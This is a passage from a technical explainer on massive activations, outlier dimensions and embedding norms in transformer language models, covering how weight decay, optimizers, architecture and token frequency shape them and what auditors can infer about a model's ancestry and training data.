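The peak is therefore proportional to λ^(−1/2). If a developer quadruples λ, the predicted peak halves, for example from 400 to 200.

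McClendon and colleagues tested weight decay coefficients (λ) of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The size of the peak followed a power of λ, with an exponent between −0.51 and −0.57 depending on how they estimated it, so quadrupling λ would reduce the peak to between 45% and 49% of its former size. Each doubling of λ also made the peak occur earlier, by roughly the same number of steps. With no decay, the activation did not peak during the run.

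The inverse-square assumption comes from these same peaks, so their agreement with the formula does not confirm it. The growth before the peak is a better check. The assumption implies that the length of w should increase with the square root of training time while decay is still weak compared with growth, and it did. Still, the evidence comes from four settings of one small model.

The researchers also tested weight decay more directly by training a checkpoint from near the peak for another 8,000 steps, with and without decay. Both runs used the same batches and started with the same optimizer averages. The median activation kept rising without decay but fell with it, by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate followed its usual downward schedule.

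This is good evidence that weight decay causes the median activation size to start falling. The massive activation was noisier, and with weight decay and a constant learning rate it levelled off instead of falling. If the largest activation stays the same while the median falls by 11%, their ratio rises by about 12%. Weight decay could therefore move an activation past the threshold of 1,000 times the median without making it larger.

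The balance also does not explain why massive activations shrink after their peak. With λ at 0.1, the length of the writer rows rose from 10.8 to 11.5 while the activation declined, so the activation per unit of length fell from 4.2 to 3.2. This contradicts the assumption that size is proportional to the length of w, and McClendon and colleagues have not found the reason. An auditor usually sees only a finished model, whose activations may be well past their peak, so she could not use this formula to predict their size even if she knew λ.

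Earlier work on larger models also found that weight decay matters. In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) trained models of the same architecture with different settings and measured how much performance they lost when rounded to 8 bits, a loss that outlier dimensions make worse. With 6 billion parameters, the loss was 1.36% when weight decay was 0.001 and 0.09% when it was 0.1. Gradient clipping, which caps the gradient's size at each update, reduced the loss. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, increased it, as did training in a 16-bit number format with a narrower range.

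Except at the highest dropout rate, the models performed about equally well before rounding. Two developers could therefore train equally capable models on the same data and get very different outliers. But rounding loss is an indirect measure, and outlier dimensions are not the same as massive activations, so this supports McClendon and colleagues' result without replicating it.

### Why size is not a record of raw gradient

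In Pythia-410m, McClendon and colleagues measured the maintaining force on large channels at steps 16,000, 32,000 and 48,000. Computed from raw gradients, this force was around 10⁻⁴, about a hundred times smaller than the decay coefficient of 10⁻², so raw gradients could not have kept these channels large. After AdamW's rescaling, the force on the large channels was above 10⁻², while the force on randomly chosen channels stayed near zero.

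The researchers did not have the optimizer's averages from the original training run, so they approximated them with 200 small batches of Wikipedia text. Pythia's training batches were much larger and therefore less noisy, so the exact rescaled values may not match those in training. The contrast between large and random channels is more informative than the exact values.

Even the rescaled force does not predict which large channels will last. Some of the top 40 channels at step 16,000 lost more than 80% of their size by the end of training, yet the forces on them overlapped with those on the ten channels that finished largest. One surviving channel even had a negative force on text from outside the training data.

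These measurements make it harder to infer from an activation's size where gradients were largest. Size depends more on how consistently the gradient pushed the writer rows in one direction, and on how strongly decay opposed it, than on the gradient's magnitude. If a developer multiplied the loss by ten, every raw gradient would be ten times larger, but a / √b would be the same, so AdamW would produce practically the same model with the same massive activations.

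Gradient sinks may still cause the growth. When Yihong Chen and colleagues reduced the gradient at the first token in their V-scale experiment, the activations there shrank. Under AdamW, however, the extra gradient may matter because it makes updates to the writer rows more consistent, not because it is large. Massive activations could then still reflect training pressure, meaning accumulated weight change, but would be a poor measure of raw gradient.

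The same arithmetic applies to rare training examples. If a weight receives a gradient of 1 in one step out of 100 and 0 in the rest, a and b both average 0.01, so a / √b is about 0.1. A gradient of 1,000 at the same frequency gives the same result. An auditor therefore can't infer how strong the gradients from a few unusual examples were from the size of their effect.

### One large channel or a large token

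McClendon and colleagues removed large channels one at a time, and the results suggested that gradient shrinkage follows the scale of the whole token. They also tested whether further training regulates the largest channel in particular.

Two altered copies of the 51-million-parameter model started from the same checkpoint. One had the writer rows of its largest channel doubled. The other had its top 16 channels enlarged by a smaller factor, chosen to raise the token's rms by the same amount. The first change distorted the vector's direction 11 times as much as the second. After 300 more training steps, the excess rms had fallen by 73% in the first copy and 71% in the second. Training seems to have corrected the token's overall size, largely regardless of which channels carried the excess.

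The large channels can also partly substitute for one another. In Pythia-410m at step 16,000, removing any one of the top three reduced the average share of attention on the sink by no more than 0.015. Removing all three reduced it by 0.08, about three times the sum of their separate effects.

The distinction between channel and token matters less as training continues, because a few channels come to account for almost all of the token's scale. The top three channels' share of the sink token's squared length rose from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at the end of training. McClendon and colleagues could run the matched comparison only in their small model, where many channels had similar sizes, and they do not assume that the result holds once a few channels dominate.

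An auditor has reason to measure a token's rms as well as its largest activation. A vector with three activations of 1,000 is about as long as a vector with one of 1,732. If one seed produces three large channels and another produces one, their largest activations could therefore differ by a factor of about 1.7 even though RMSNorm shrinks their gradients equally.

### Could the channels identify a model's ancestry?

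Because the channel numbers are arbitrary, they could help identify a model's ancestor. A 1,024-channel model has about 178 million possible sets of three channels. If all were equally likely, two unrelated models would almost never share a set. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that massive activations usually stay in the same place when developers turn a base model into a chat model.

A match on a single channel is much weaker evidence. Two unrelated models with 4,096 channels each have about a 1 in 4,096 chance of sharing their largest channel. But 100 such models form 4,950 pairs, so about one pair should match by accident. These figures assume that every channel is equally likely to become the largest, and three seeds are too few to establish that.

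Channel numbers are also easy to disguise. Someone could renumber a model's channels and reorder the rows and columns of its matrices to match. The outputs would stay the same, but the massive activations would appear in channels with different numbers.

No one appears to have published a test of whether massive-activation channels can identify a model's ancestor. The closest work is *SeedPrints* (2025), in which Tong, Wang and colleagues use other traces of the seed. They give two models the same random input vectors and find the output channels with the lowest average values in each. For every channel on both lists, they rank the inputs by the value they produce in that channel and measure how well the two models' rankings agree. If agreement across these channels is significantly higher than for random numbers, they conclude that the models share an ancestor.

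Tong and colleagues trained small models from four seeds on about 10 billion tokens. The test linked each trained model to its own starting weights but not to those of the other seeds, even though all the models had learned from the same data in the same order. The test also worked on larger models descended from LLaMA2-7B, including CodeLlama-7B, which was trained on a further 500 billion tokens. The p-value for CodeLlama-7B was 0.002, not far below the threshold of 0.01, so the trace may eventually become too weak to detect.

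Li and colleagues, an overlapping team, instead use the channels with the highest average values. This is closer to a test of extreme activations, but they measure final-layer values on random inputs. Massive activations usually occur at the first token in the middle layers, and may be in different channels from the ones they use.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) identifies a model's ancestors from its weights alone. The tool samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that might occupy 15 gigabytes. It compares four things with a database of known models: how widely the weights vary in each layer, the gains and biases, a sample of individual weights, and the singular values of some matrices. Renumbering the channels does not change the singular values. Bin Adil and Aamir compared 15 published models with 8 candidate ancestors. The tool ranked the correct ancestor first in all 13 cases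 where the candidates included it, and made no false matches among the other 107 pairs.

modelDNA does not measure activations, but the gains may carry some of the same information. McClendon and colleagues found that the eight largest channels in one layer had gains between about 0.65 and 0.84, while the median for ordinary channels was about 1.25. Massive-activation channels may therefore add little to a test that already uses the gains. They would be quicker to check, since finding them takes only a few passages of text.

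A direct test would need models with known ancestors and convincing negative examples. Tong and colleagues warn that earlier studies mostly tested fine-tuned models, whose ancestors are easier to identify. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), which proposes another weight-based test, gives an example of a harder comparison. In one experiment, the researchers made 15 descendants of each original model by fine-tuning, pruning, rounding or slightly changing its weights. They compared these with 8 models of the same architecture from different seeds, and with 3 that had learned to imitate the original's outputs without inheriting its weights.

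Even a reliable test of ancestry would not reveal the training data. SeedPrints, for example, can separate models that learned from identical data. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compares the tokens to which models assign the highest probability after 250 factual prompts. Pythia models that shared training data but no weights had an average similarity of 0.48, compared with 0.39 for fine-tuned models and their bases and 0.22 for models with no documented relationship. Similar outputs can therefore reflect shared data.

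An auditor might still use massive-activation channels to find a suspicious model's base, which could then serve as her reference model.

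## How architecture and training stage change the largest activation

An auditor who has found the base model of a suspicious model can run both on the same texts and compare their largest activations, M. To interpret a difference, she needs to know how much ordinary later training changes M and how much M varies for other reasons. Luxuan Chen and colleagues measured M in 27 versions of open models from eight families. Instruction tuning and longer training changed M by at most a third, while models of similar size but different design differed by factors of ten or more.

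### Measuring 27 models

The researchers assembled 5,000 texts, including web pages, code, mathematics, reference works and Chinese text. Most were about 4,096 tokens long, and they totaled about 19.5 million tokens. Every model processed the same texts, using its own family's tokenizer. The researchers recorded activations in the embeddings, in the residual stream after each layer, in the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks, at the gates inside the feed-forward blocks, and after the final normalization. In 22 of the 24 models in the main comparison, the largest activation across all these points was in the residual stream.

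M ranged from 122 in Qwen3.5-0.8B to 696,320 in Gemma3-27B-it, a factor of about 5,700. Larger models within a family usually had a higher M, although it was lower in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model than in the 2-billion one. A model's generation could matter more than its size. Among dense Qwen models of roughly 30 billion parameters, M was 30,848 in Qwen2.5, 35,328 in Qwen3 and about 1,850 in Qwen3.5.

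Luxuan Chen and colleagues also list the peak at one representative layer of each model, chosen to test for massive activations. This peak can be much lower than M. For Qwen3.5-27B it is 167, about an eleventh of M. Comparing 167 with the mixture-of-experts model's 132 would suggest that the two designs hardly differ, but the ratio of their M values is 14. The table below uses M.

| Comparison | First model | Second model | Second relative to first |
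|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (dense) and Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 35,328 | 1,512 | 23.4 times lower |
| Qwen3.5-27B (dense) and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (mixture of experts) | about 1,850 | 132 | 14.0 times lower |
| Qwen2.5-7B, text-only and vision-language | 13,248 | 8,256 | 1.6 times lower |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base and Instruct | 7,968 | 7,968 | unchanged |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base and Instruct | 13,248 | 13,312 | 0.5% higher |
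| Qwen2.5-32B, base and Instruct | 30,848 | 22,144 | 28% lower |
| Ling-mini after 5 and 20 trillion tokens | 7,648 | 10,240 | 34% higher |

The gap between dense and mixture-of-experts models is the largest in the table, but it comes from only two pairs of models from related families. Developers may also have trained the paired models differently. Using fewer parameters per token probably doesn't explain the gap. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion parameters per token, but the dense Qwen3-1.7B, which uses fewer, has a peak more than nine times as high, at least 14,208. Some mixture-of-experts models also have high peaks, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which reaches at least 43,008.

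### What later training changed

Luxuan Chen and colleagues found that instruction tuning of the Qwen2.5 models mainly affected late layers and left the high peaks in the middle layers almost unchanged. The 32-billion-parameter base model has a representative-layer peak of 22,144, which equals the Instruct version's M. Instruction tuning probably removed a higher peak in a late layer, leaving the older, lower one as the maximum. An auditor would learn more by comparing the two models layer by layer than by comparing M alone.

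The 7-billion-parameter model's change from 13,248 to 13,312 is close to the limit of what the measurement could detect. All the peaks the researchers list between 8,192 and 16,384 are multiples of 64, as expected from a 16-bit number format with that spacing. The two values are one step apart, so the difference before rounding could be anything from almost zero to about 1%.

Such a small change in M may reflect a small change in the weights. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, compared the weights of the same two models. Instruction tuning had altered all but 2 of the 339 weight tensors, but the difference averaged only 1.5% of the size of the original weights. The cosine similarity was 0.9997, where 1 means exactly the same direction. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which developers made by training the base model further on a large amount of code, the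 similarity was about 0.64. Luxuan Chen and colleagues did not include the Coder model, so their results do not show how M responds to such heavy retraining.

Ling-mini's M rose during pretraining, from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens to 9,024 after 10 trillion, 9,600 after 15 trillion and 10,240 after 20 trillion. The peak's ratio to the median activation in its token rose from about 2,100 to 7,800, almost entirely between 15 and 20 trillion tokens, because the median fell from 4.06 to 1.32. More training doesn't always increase M, since doubling the training data halved the largest activation in the model that Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained.

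### Would a small shift stand out?

M is a maximum, so a single unusual text can determine it. To check how much the choice of texts matters, Luxuan Chen and colleagues repeatedly drew subsets of 1,000 and 2,000 texts for four of the models. The standard deviation of M across subsets was at most 10.1% of its mean with 1,000 texts and 8.2% with 2,000. It should be smaller still with all 5,000.

An auditor might measure a model on 1,000 texts and compare the result with someone else's figure for the base model on a different 1,000. If each measurement varies by 10.1%, their difference varies by √2 × 10.1%, or about 14%. The auditor couldn't detect a shift of 0.5% against that variation, but could probably detect a shift of 34%, which is more than twice as large as the typical variation.

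Running the same texts through both models gives a much tighter comparison. If a text produces an unusually high peak in the base model, it will probably do so in a close descendant too, so much of the variation cancels. Let σ be the variation of each measurement and r the correlation between the two models' peaks across different sets of texts. The standard deviation of the difference is then

σ√(2(1 − r))

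With σ at 10.1%, a correlation of 0.99 reduces the standard deviation of the difference between two models from 14% to 1.4%, and a correlation of 0.999 reduces it to 0.45%. The researchers reported the variation only for individual models, so the real correlation is unknown. A forward pass has almost no randomness, so the auditor can treat even a 0.5% difference on the texts she used as real, apart from rounding. The correlation matters if she wants to know whether other texts would show the same difference. She could also compare the peaks text by text, which would give her 5,000 paired differences instead of one.

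Detecting a change in M does not show what caused it. Ordinary instruction tuning changed M by 0%, 0.5% and −28% in three models from one family. If an undisclosed fine-tuning run lowered M by 10%, the auditor could measure the drop, but it would be well within the range of changes from ordinary training.

Without a reference model, she has to compare M with its values in other models. Suppose that among models of similar size and type, the logarithm of M is normally distributed, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of three in M. A training history that raises M by 34% then moves the centre of that distribution by about a quarter of a standard deviation. A measured value exactly at the new centre would be only 1.04 times as probable with that history as without it. If the history raised M by 0.5%, the two probabilities would be practically equal.

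### How a feed-forward block produces a massive activation

Shangwen Sun and colleagues traced massive activations to one or two early feed-forward blocks. In LLaMA2-7B, the block is in the second layer. It computes

F(h) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h)

Here h is the token's normalized vector, each W is a weight matrix, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU is a smooth function that stays close to its input for large positive numbers and close to zero for large negative ones. If SiLU(x) is roughly x, every output channel is a sum of products of pairs of entries in h. In the channels with massive activations, a single direction s dominates this sum, so the output in channel k is approximately

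F(h)_k ≈ λ_k (s · h)²

where s has length 1 and λ_k sets the strength of the amplification.

The square makes the block very selective about the direction of h. In a model with 4,096 channels, h has a length of about 64, ignoring the learned gains. If h points along s, (s · h)² is 4,096, but if the cosine between them is only 0.1, it is about 41. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that the large channels share nearly the same s, so they become large together, in ratios fixed by their values of λ_k.

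The first token reliably points in the direction s because it can attend only to itself. Early attention blocks therefore apply the same linear map to it in every text, and training can shape that map to turn almost any first token towards s. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, which has a similar effect.

The pre-norm design then preserves the massive activations, because RMSNorm rescales only the copy of the vector that each block reads. Middle blocks typically add only a hundredth to a thousandth as much to their channels. Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks cancel the massive activations by adding values of similar size and opposite sign.

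In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that massive activations first appear at a single layer in models of several sizes and families. In Qwen3-4B, this is layer 7, where the first token's vector aligns unusually well with the largest RMSNorm gains and the feed-forward block amplifies it further. This suggests that the gains, which Shangwen Sun and colleagues absorb into the neighbouring matrices, help set the size of these activations.

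The approximation that Mao and colleagues dispute is SiLU(x) ≈ x. The cosine similarity between SiLU's input and output was 0.97 for the first token in LLaMA2-7B but only 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Their own derivation starts from the single gating channel that triggers massive activations. If its value x is large and positive, the block's output approaches

F(h) ≈ x² Σ g_j u_j w_j, summed over all j with g_j > 0

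where g_j and u_j are the weights from the gating channel to hidden unit j in W_gate and W_up, and w_j is the column of W_down for that unit. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, one column accounts for almost the entire sum, and it has very large entries in the channels where massive activations appear. In other models, two or three similar columns share this role. Some models need a large negative value in the gating channel instead.

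In both derivations, the output grows with the square of its input, and its shape comes from a small set of trained weights. If x, g_j, u_j and the entries of w_j all grew by 1%, the massive activation would grow by about 5%, because x is squared. A small but coordinated change in a few weights could therefore change M, while a larger change elsewhere might barely affect it. Mao and colleagues do not explain why pretraining settles on a particular gating channel.

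### Designs without massive activations

If normalization and residual addition preserve massive activations, changing either should reduce them. Shangwen Sun and colleagues tested this by changing the design of their seven-billion-parameter model.

| Design | Largest activation | Heads with a sink | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Attention blocks in place of feed-forward blocks | 637 | 73.9% | 10.8 |
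| Extra RMSNorm on each block's output | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Extra RMSNorm, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| Gate on each head, dependent on the current token's vector | 186 | 6.4% | 10.1 |
| Gate on each head, the same for every input | 1,884 | 41.3% | 10.1 |

An extra RMSNorm, which limits how much a block can add to the residual stream at once, reduced the largest activation by a factor of seven but barely changed the share of heads with a sink. Feed-forward blocks produce massive activations efficiently, but smaller massive activations also formed without these blocks, building up over several layers.

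A gate that depends on the current token's vector can shut off a head with nothing useful to add, so the head no longer needs to direct its attention to a sink. Most of the sinks remained with a fixed gate, which cannot do this.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced these gates in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* and tested them on mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters. They averaged each layer's largest activation across layers, which usually gives a lower figure than M. A gate on the attention output reduced this average from 1,053 to 94 and the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. It also improved perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76. A gate on the value vectors instead reduced the average to 125 but left 29.7% of attention on the first token. This resembles the result for V-scale, which also acts on the values.

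Changing the residual connections can also prevent massive activations. In *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026), an ordinary pre-norm model developed massive activations after its seventh layer, while two models with different connections between layers showed no significant ones. An auditor who finds no massive activations may therefore have learned only that the model's developers used one of these designs.

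### Artifact or function

Researchers disagree about whether massive activations are a side effect of the architecture or something the model needs. Shangwen Sun and colleagues consider them an artifact of pre-norm models, mainly because several designs suppress them without raising perplexity. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* instead proposes that massive activations limit mixing between ordinary tokens and the attention sink, while attention sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens. The researchers also found that removing the sink token's value vector can restore attention sinks without massive activations. If so, massive activations are useful in a standard model, but another mechanism can serve the same function.

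*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) tested one version of the artifact explanation. An ordinary residual stream holds both intermediate work and the information the model uses for its final prediction. If massive activations were a workaround for the conflict between these roles, giving each role its own stream should remove them. Vemula trained models with a working stream that blocks could overwrite and a protected stream that blocks could only add to. By the end of training, the models made their predictions from the protected stream alone.

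The main measure was the ratio of the largest channel's average size to the median channel's. At 290 million parameters, this ratio was 28.3 in a standard model and 7.0 in the protected stream. The protected stream's outlier was smaller but more concentrated on the first token. Its dominant channel was 3.36 times as large there as its average across all tokens, compared with 1.01 times in the standard model. Vemula then added a stronger penalty to make the model write to the protected stream less often. The first-token ratio rose to 4.69, and the same channel was the largest in 96% of layers, up from 58%.

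Vemula concludes that the model rebuilds the outlier wherever it stores its answer, which favours a functional explanation. A simpler possibility is that the model copied the outlier. The protected stream receives its contents from the working stream through a learned map that starts as an exact copy, and the outlier occupied the same channel in both. A standard model with normalized queries and keys reached about the same perplexity, yet its dominant channel was smaller on the first token than elsewhere. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that every model needs a large value at that position. The models were also small, and each design had only one seed.

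Part of the disagreement comes from assuming that every model needs what a finished model relies on. Shi and colleagues blanked the first token's input to the attention blocks in an already fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, starting at the layer where massive activations appear. Average accuracy on five tests fell from 64% to 38%. When they fine-tuned the model with the same blanking in place, it reached 62%. The finished model depended on that token, but a fairly short period of training allowed it to work without the token.

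A massive activation's existence and its size can have different causes. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found massive activations in their standard seven-billion-parameter design under every training setting they tried. The size ranged from 1,447 with a low learning rate to 42,365 when the loss covered only positions 1,024 to 5,120, and it reached 12,275 without weight decay. The largest value is 29 times the smallest, a wider gap than either of those between dense and mixture-of-experts models. All these runs used the same collection of web text, so differences in subject matter cannot explain the variation.

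## Token frequency in outlier dimensions and embedding norms

Architecture and training settings account for most of the known differences in the size of massive activations. Two other kinds of unusual value, outlier dimensions and embedding norms, depend on how often each token appeared in the training data. An outlier dimension is a channel with large values across many tokens. An embedding norm is the length of a token's embedding, the vector that enters the residual stream before the first layer. For an auditor, an unusually small norm can be the most informative of these values.

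### Outliers in BERT

*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) studied BERT, an older Google model that fills in masked words. In BERT, a LayerNorm step follows each block and has two learned numbers per channel, a scaling factor and a bias. The paper looked for channels where both numbers were at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers. BERT-base has two such channels, 308 and 381. Setting their 48 scaling factors and biases to zero raised the model's loss from 2.30 to 4.53, while doing the same to random channels raised it only to 2.31.

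To find out when such channels form, Kovaleva and colleagues trained a smaller version, BERT-medium, and saved it every 2,000 steps. The scaling factors and biases began to diverge after about 50,000 steps, roughly when the loss began to fall. The researchers left the cause open and did not test token frequency. The learning-rate warm-up also ended at about that point, so the timing alone is not enough to identify the cause.

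In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) ran Wikipedia text through BERT-base and compared the size of each token's activation in the outlier channels with the token's frequency in a close reconstruction of BERT's training data. The two correlated much more strongly than in random channels. For channel 381, the correlation peaked in layers 4 to 6, where removing the channel also did the most harm. For channel 308, it was strongest in the early layers, but removing the channel did more harm in the late ones.

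Common words share other properties that could explain a correlation, so Puccetti and colleagues also trained three BERT-medium models from the same starting weights on different versions of the text. The first version had a separator token after every sentence. The second had one only after every 256 tokens, which made separators about ten times rarer. The third kept the sentence separators but replaced many common tokens with random rare ones. The table gives each model's accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

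| Training text | Accuracy | Accuracy without the most damaging outlier | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% | 378 |
| Separator after every 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% | 378 |
| Many common tokens replaced | 76.8% | 74.4% | 362 |

Making common tokens rarer reduced the damage from 12.7 points to 2.4. But it also made the text less coherent and the model worse, which Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge could explain part of the difference. The second model fits the frequency explanation less well, because it was trained on fewer separators but depended more on its outlier. They suggest this was because it had only one outlier channel. They also found damaging outliers in an image classifier, which has no vocabulary, so uneven word frequencies can't be necessary for every outlier.

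The most damaging outlier moved from channel 378 to channel 362 when the token frequencies changed, even though the starting weights were the same. The training data can therefore affect an outlier's location as well as its importance. An auditor still couldn't infer the token frequencies from the channel number.

### How outliers in the last layer favour common words

Macocco and colleagues looked for outlier dimensions in the last layer of eight newer models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model 50,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 words and had it predict the next token. They then set the outlier dimensions to zero and repeated the test.

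| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy | Accuracy without them | Different tokens predicted | Different tokens without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12b | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7b | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama-8b | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo2-13b | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen-14b | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
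| OPT-13b | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma-9b | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| Stable-12b | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

In the first five models, removing the outliers lowered accuracy by 5 to 18 points and made the predictions more varied. Removing the same number of random channels never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points.

Macocco and colleagues also did the reverse, zeroing every dimension except the outliers. Pythia-12b then predicted only 195 different tokens and chose "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. It was still right 4.7% of the time, because "the" and "a" together are the correct answer for 7.5% of the passages. When they kept the same number of random dimensions instead, accuracy was below 0.1%.

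The effect comes from the last step of the calculation. A model scores each candidate token t by multiplying the last-layer vector c by that token's row u_t in the output matrix:

score_t = Σ c_i u_ti, summed over all channels i

A token's score is the sum of a part from the outlier dimensions and a part from all the other channels. Common tokens tend to have output rows that match the outliers, so the outliers raise those tokens' scores.

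Macocco and colleagues examined passages where Pythia-12b predicted a less common word, "States". The outliers still added about 5 to the score for "the", much as they did where the model predicted "the". They raised the score for "States" only slightly, so other channels must have outweighed them to produce that prediction.

Suppose the outliers added 1 to the score for "States". On their own, they would then make "the" e⁴, or about 55, times as probable as "States". The other 5,084 channels would have to favor "States" by more than 4 to make it the more probable word, and in these passages they favored it by enough to do so. The outliers therefore add a nearly constant bias toward common words, which the rest of the model overrides when another word fits the context better.

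At training step 500, Pythia-12b had only one outlier dimension but already predicted common words such as "the", "and" and "of" too often. By step 4,000 it had 38 outlier dimensions, and removing them had begun to lower its accuracy. Only 11 of those 38 were among the 36 in the finished model. Because the model overpredicted common words before most of the outliers appeared, a model without such outliers may have learned the same word frequencies in another way.

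In OPT-13b and Gemma-9b, the outliers' contributions to the scores add up to almost zero, and removing them barely affects accuracy. These are also the only two of the eight models with tied embeddings, which means they use the same matrix for input and output. Tying could make it harder to reserve dimensions for output frequencies, but it can't explain every exception. Stable-12b has separate matrices, yet removing its outliers made its predictions less varied. Removing BERT's outliers made it predict common words more often, which Macocco and colleagues suggest may be due to its different architecture and the different definition of an outlier.

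Outliers that favour "the" reveal very little about a model's training data, because "the" is common in almost any English text. Macocco and colleagues estimated word frequencies from Wikipedia, since most of the models' training data is not public. Their results therefore do not show whether outliers could distinguish two English training sets with different subject matter.

### Why unseen tokens have small embeddings

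Embedding norms can provide evidence about individual tokens. Developers fix a model's vocabulary before training, often using text that differs from the training data. The vocabulary may therefore contain tokens that rarely or never appear in that data.

In an untied model, the input embeddings and output rows are separate. Softmax gives every token some probability at every step, so every output row receives a gradient. An input embedding receives one only when its token is in the text. If weight decay applies to the embeddings, a token that never appears simply shrinks:

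final norm = starting norm × Π (1 − η_t λ) ≈ starting norm × e^(−Σ η_t λ)

where η_t is the learning rate at step t and λ is the weight-decay coefficient.

*Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checks this formula on OLMoE-1B-7B, whose developers published its data and training settings. The settings imply that Σ η_t λ is about 26 to 27, enough to shrink an embedding to a few trillionths of its starting length. The model has 251 embeddings with near-zero norms, 250 of which are between 3.23 and 3.50 trillionths.

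None of the 251 tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training data, and every token that did occur had a norm between 0.11 and 0.60. The sample is less than 0.01% of the 5.13 trillion tokens used in training, so it could easily have missed a rare token. The match with the formula is better evidence that the 251 tokens never appeared in training. When Liu and colleagues trained another model further, a single update moved each near-zero embedding by about 0.00035. That is roughly 100 million times the norm of the embeddings of OLMoE's unseen tokens, so even one appearance late in training should be easy to detect.

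Liu and colleagues also tested the effects of weight decay and of tying the input and output embedding matrices. They trained four small models with 500 vocabulary tokens that never appeared in the training data. With separate matrices and weight decay, the unseen embeddings shrank to about 41% of their starting length, as the formula predicts. With tied matrices, or without decay on the embeddings, they kept their normal size. The norms of OLMoE's unseen tokens vary by 1.6%, which is the variation expected from random initial vectors that all shrank by the same factor.

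The same pattern appears in published models. Liu and colleagues examined 291 of them for tokens with near-zero embeddings, counting only tokens that the tokenizer can produce from text. They found such tokens in 67 of the 190 untied models and in none of the 101 tied ones. So even if a tied model has no near-zero embeddings, an auditor can't conclude that its training data contained every token in its vocabulary.

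### Finding under-trained tokens

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents a search for under-trained tokens that also covers tied models. For untied models, the search ranks tokens by the norm of their input embeddings. For tied models, it compares each token's output row with the average row of tokens known to be unused. This works because training keeps lowering the scores of all unused tokens, which pushes their rows in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo then prompt the model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of tokens, and confirm a token as under-trained if the probability the model assigns it never reaches 1%.

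Land and Bartolo checked the method on OLMo v1.7, using the number of times each token appeared in the first pass through the model's training data. Their measures correlated strongly with these counts over the whole range, from unseen tokens to the most common. They prompted the model with every eligible token and confirmed 191 as under-trained, of which 175 were in the top 2% of candidates.

The number of under-trained tokens can indicate how well a tokenizer matches a model's training data. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose developers trained the tokenizer and the model on the same dataset, had only 10 confirmed under-trained tokens. OLMo v1.7, which uses the same tokenizer with different training data, had 178. Some of these tokens also indicate how developers processed the text. In GPT-2, tabs and carriage returns appear untrained, which suggests that the developers removed them from the training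 data. In Kimi-Linear-48B-Base, Liu and colleagues found near-zero embeddings for tokens that mark turns in a chat, which suggests that its pretraining text did not use that chat format.

The prompting test can also work without access to the weights. Mistral's "medium" model could not repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama2 models, which supported earlier signs that it was derived from Llama2 70B. Such a failure is weaker evidence of ancestry than matching weights, because unrelated models that share a tokenizer can have the same under-trained tokens.

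The norm test depends on the training recipe. In Pythia and GPT-NeoX, weight decay applies only to embeddings used at a given step, so unseen tokens have norms that are low but not near zero. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay on its embeddings, so Land and Bartolo had to use the output rows instead.

Output rows depend on the optimizer as well as on frequency. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, analysed a simple model in which each token has a single output score. RMSProp rescales gradients much as AdamW does. Its running average of the squared gradient jumps when a rare token appears, which weakens the update that should raise that token's score. If the token appears at regular intervals, its predicted probability settles at this fraction of its true frequency:

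κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1)), with κ = (1 − β₂) / (qB)

where q is the token's frequency and B is the number of tokens in a batch. For a token that makes up 1.2 in every million, with a batch of 4,096, the fraction is about 3% when β₂ is 0.95 and about 58% when β₂ is 0.99. When tokens appeared at random intervals, Kar found an even larger bias for the rarest ones. Two models could therefore see a token equally often and still treat it very differently.

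Large embedding norms are harder to interpret than near-zero ones. In OLMo v1.7, more frequent tokens have larger norms. But *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier research that found the opposite, and *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.63 between a token's count and the variance of its embedding.

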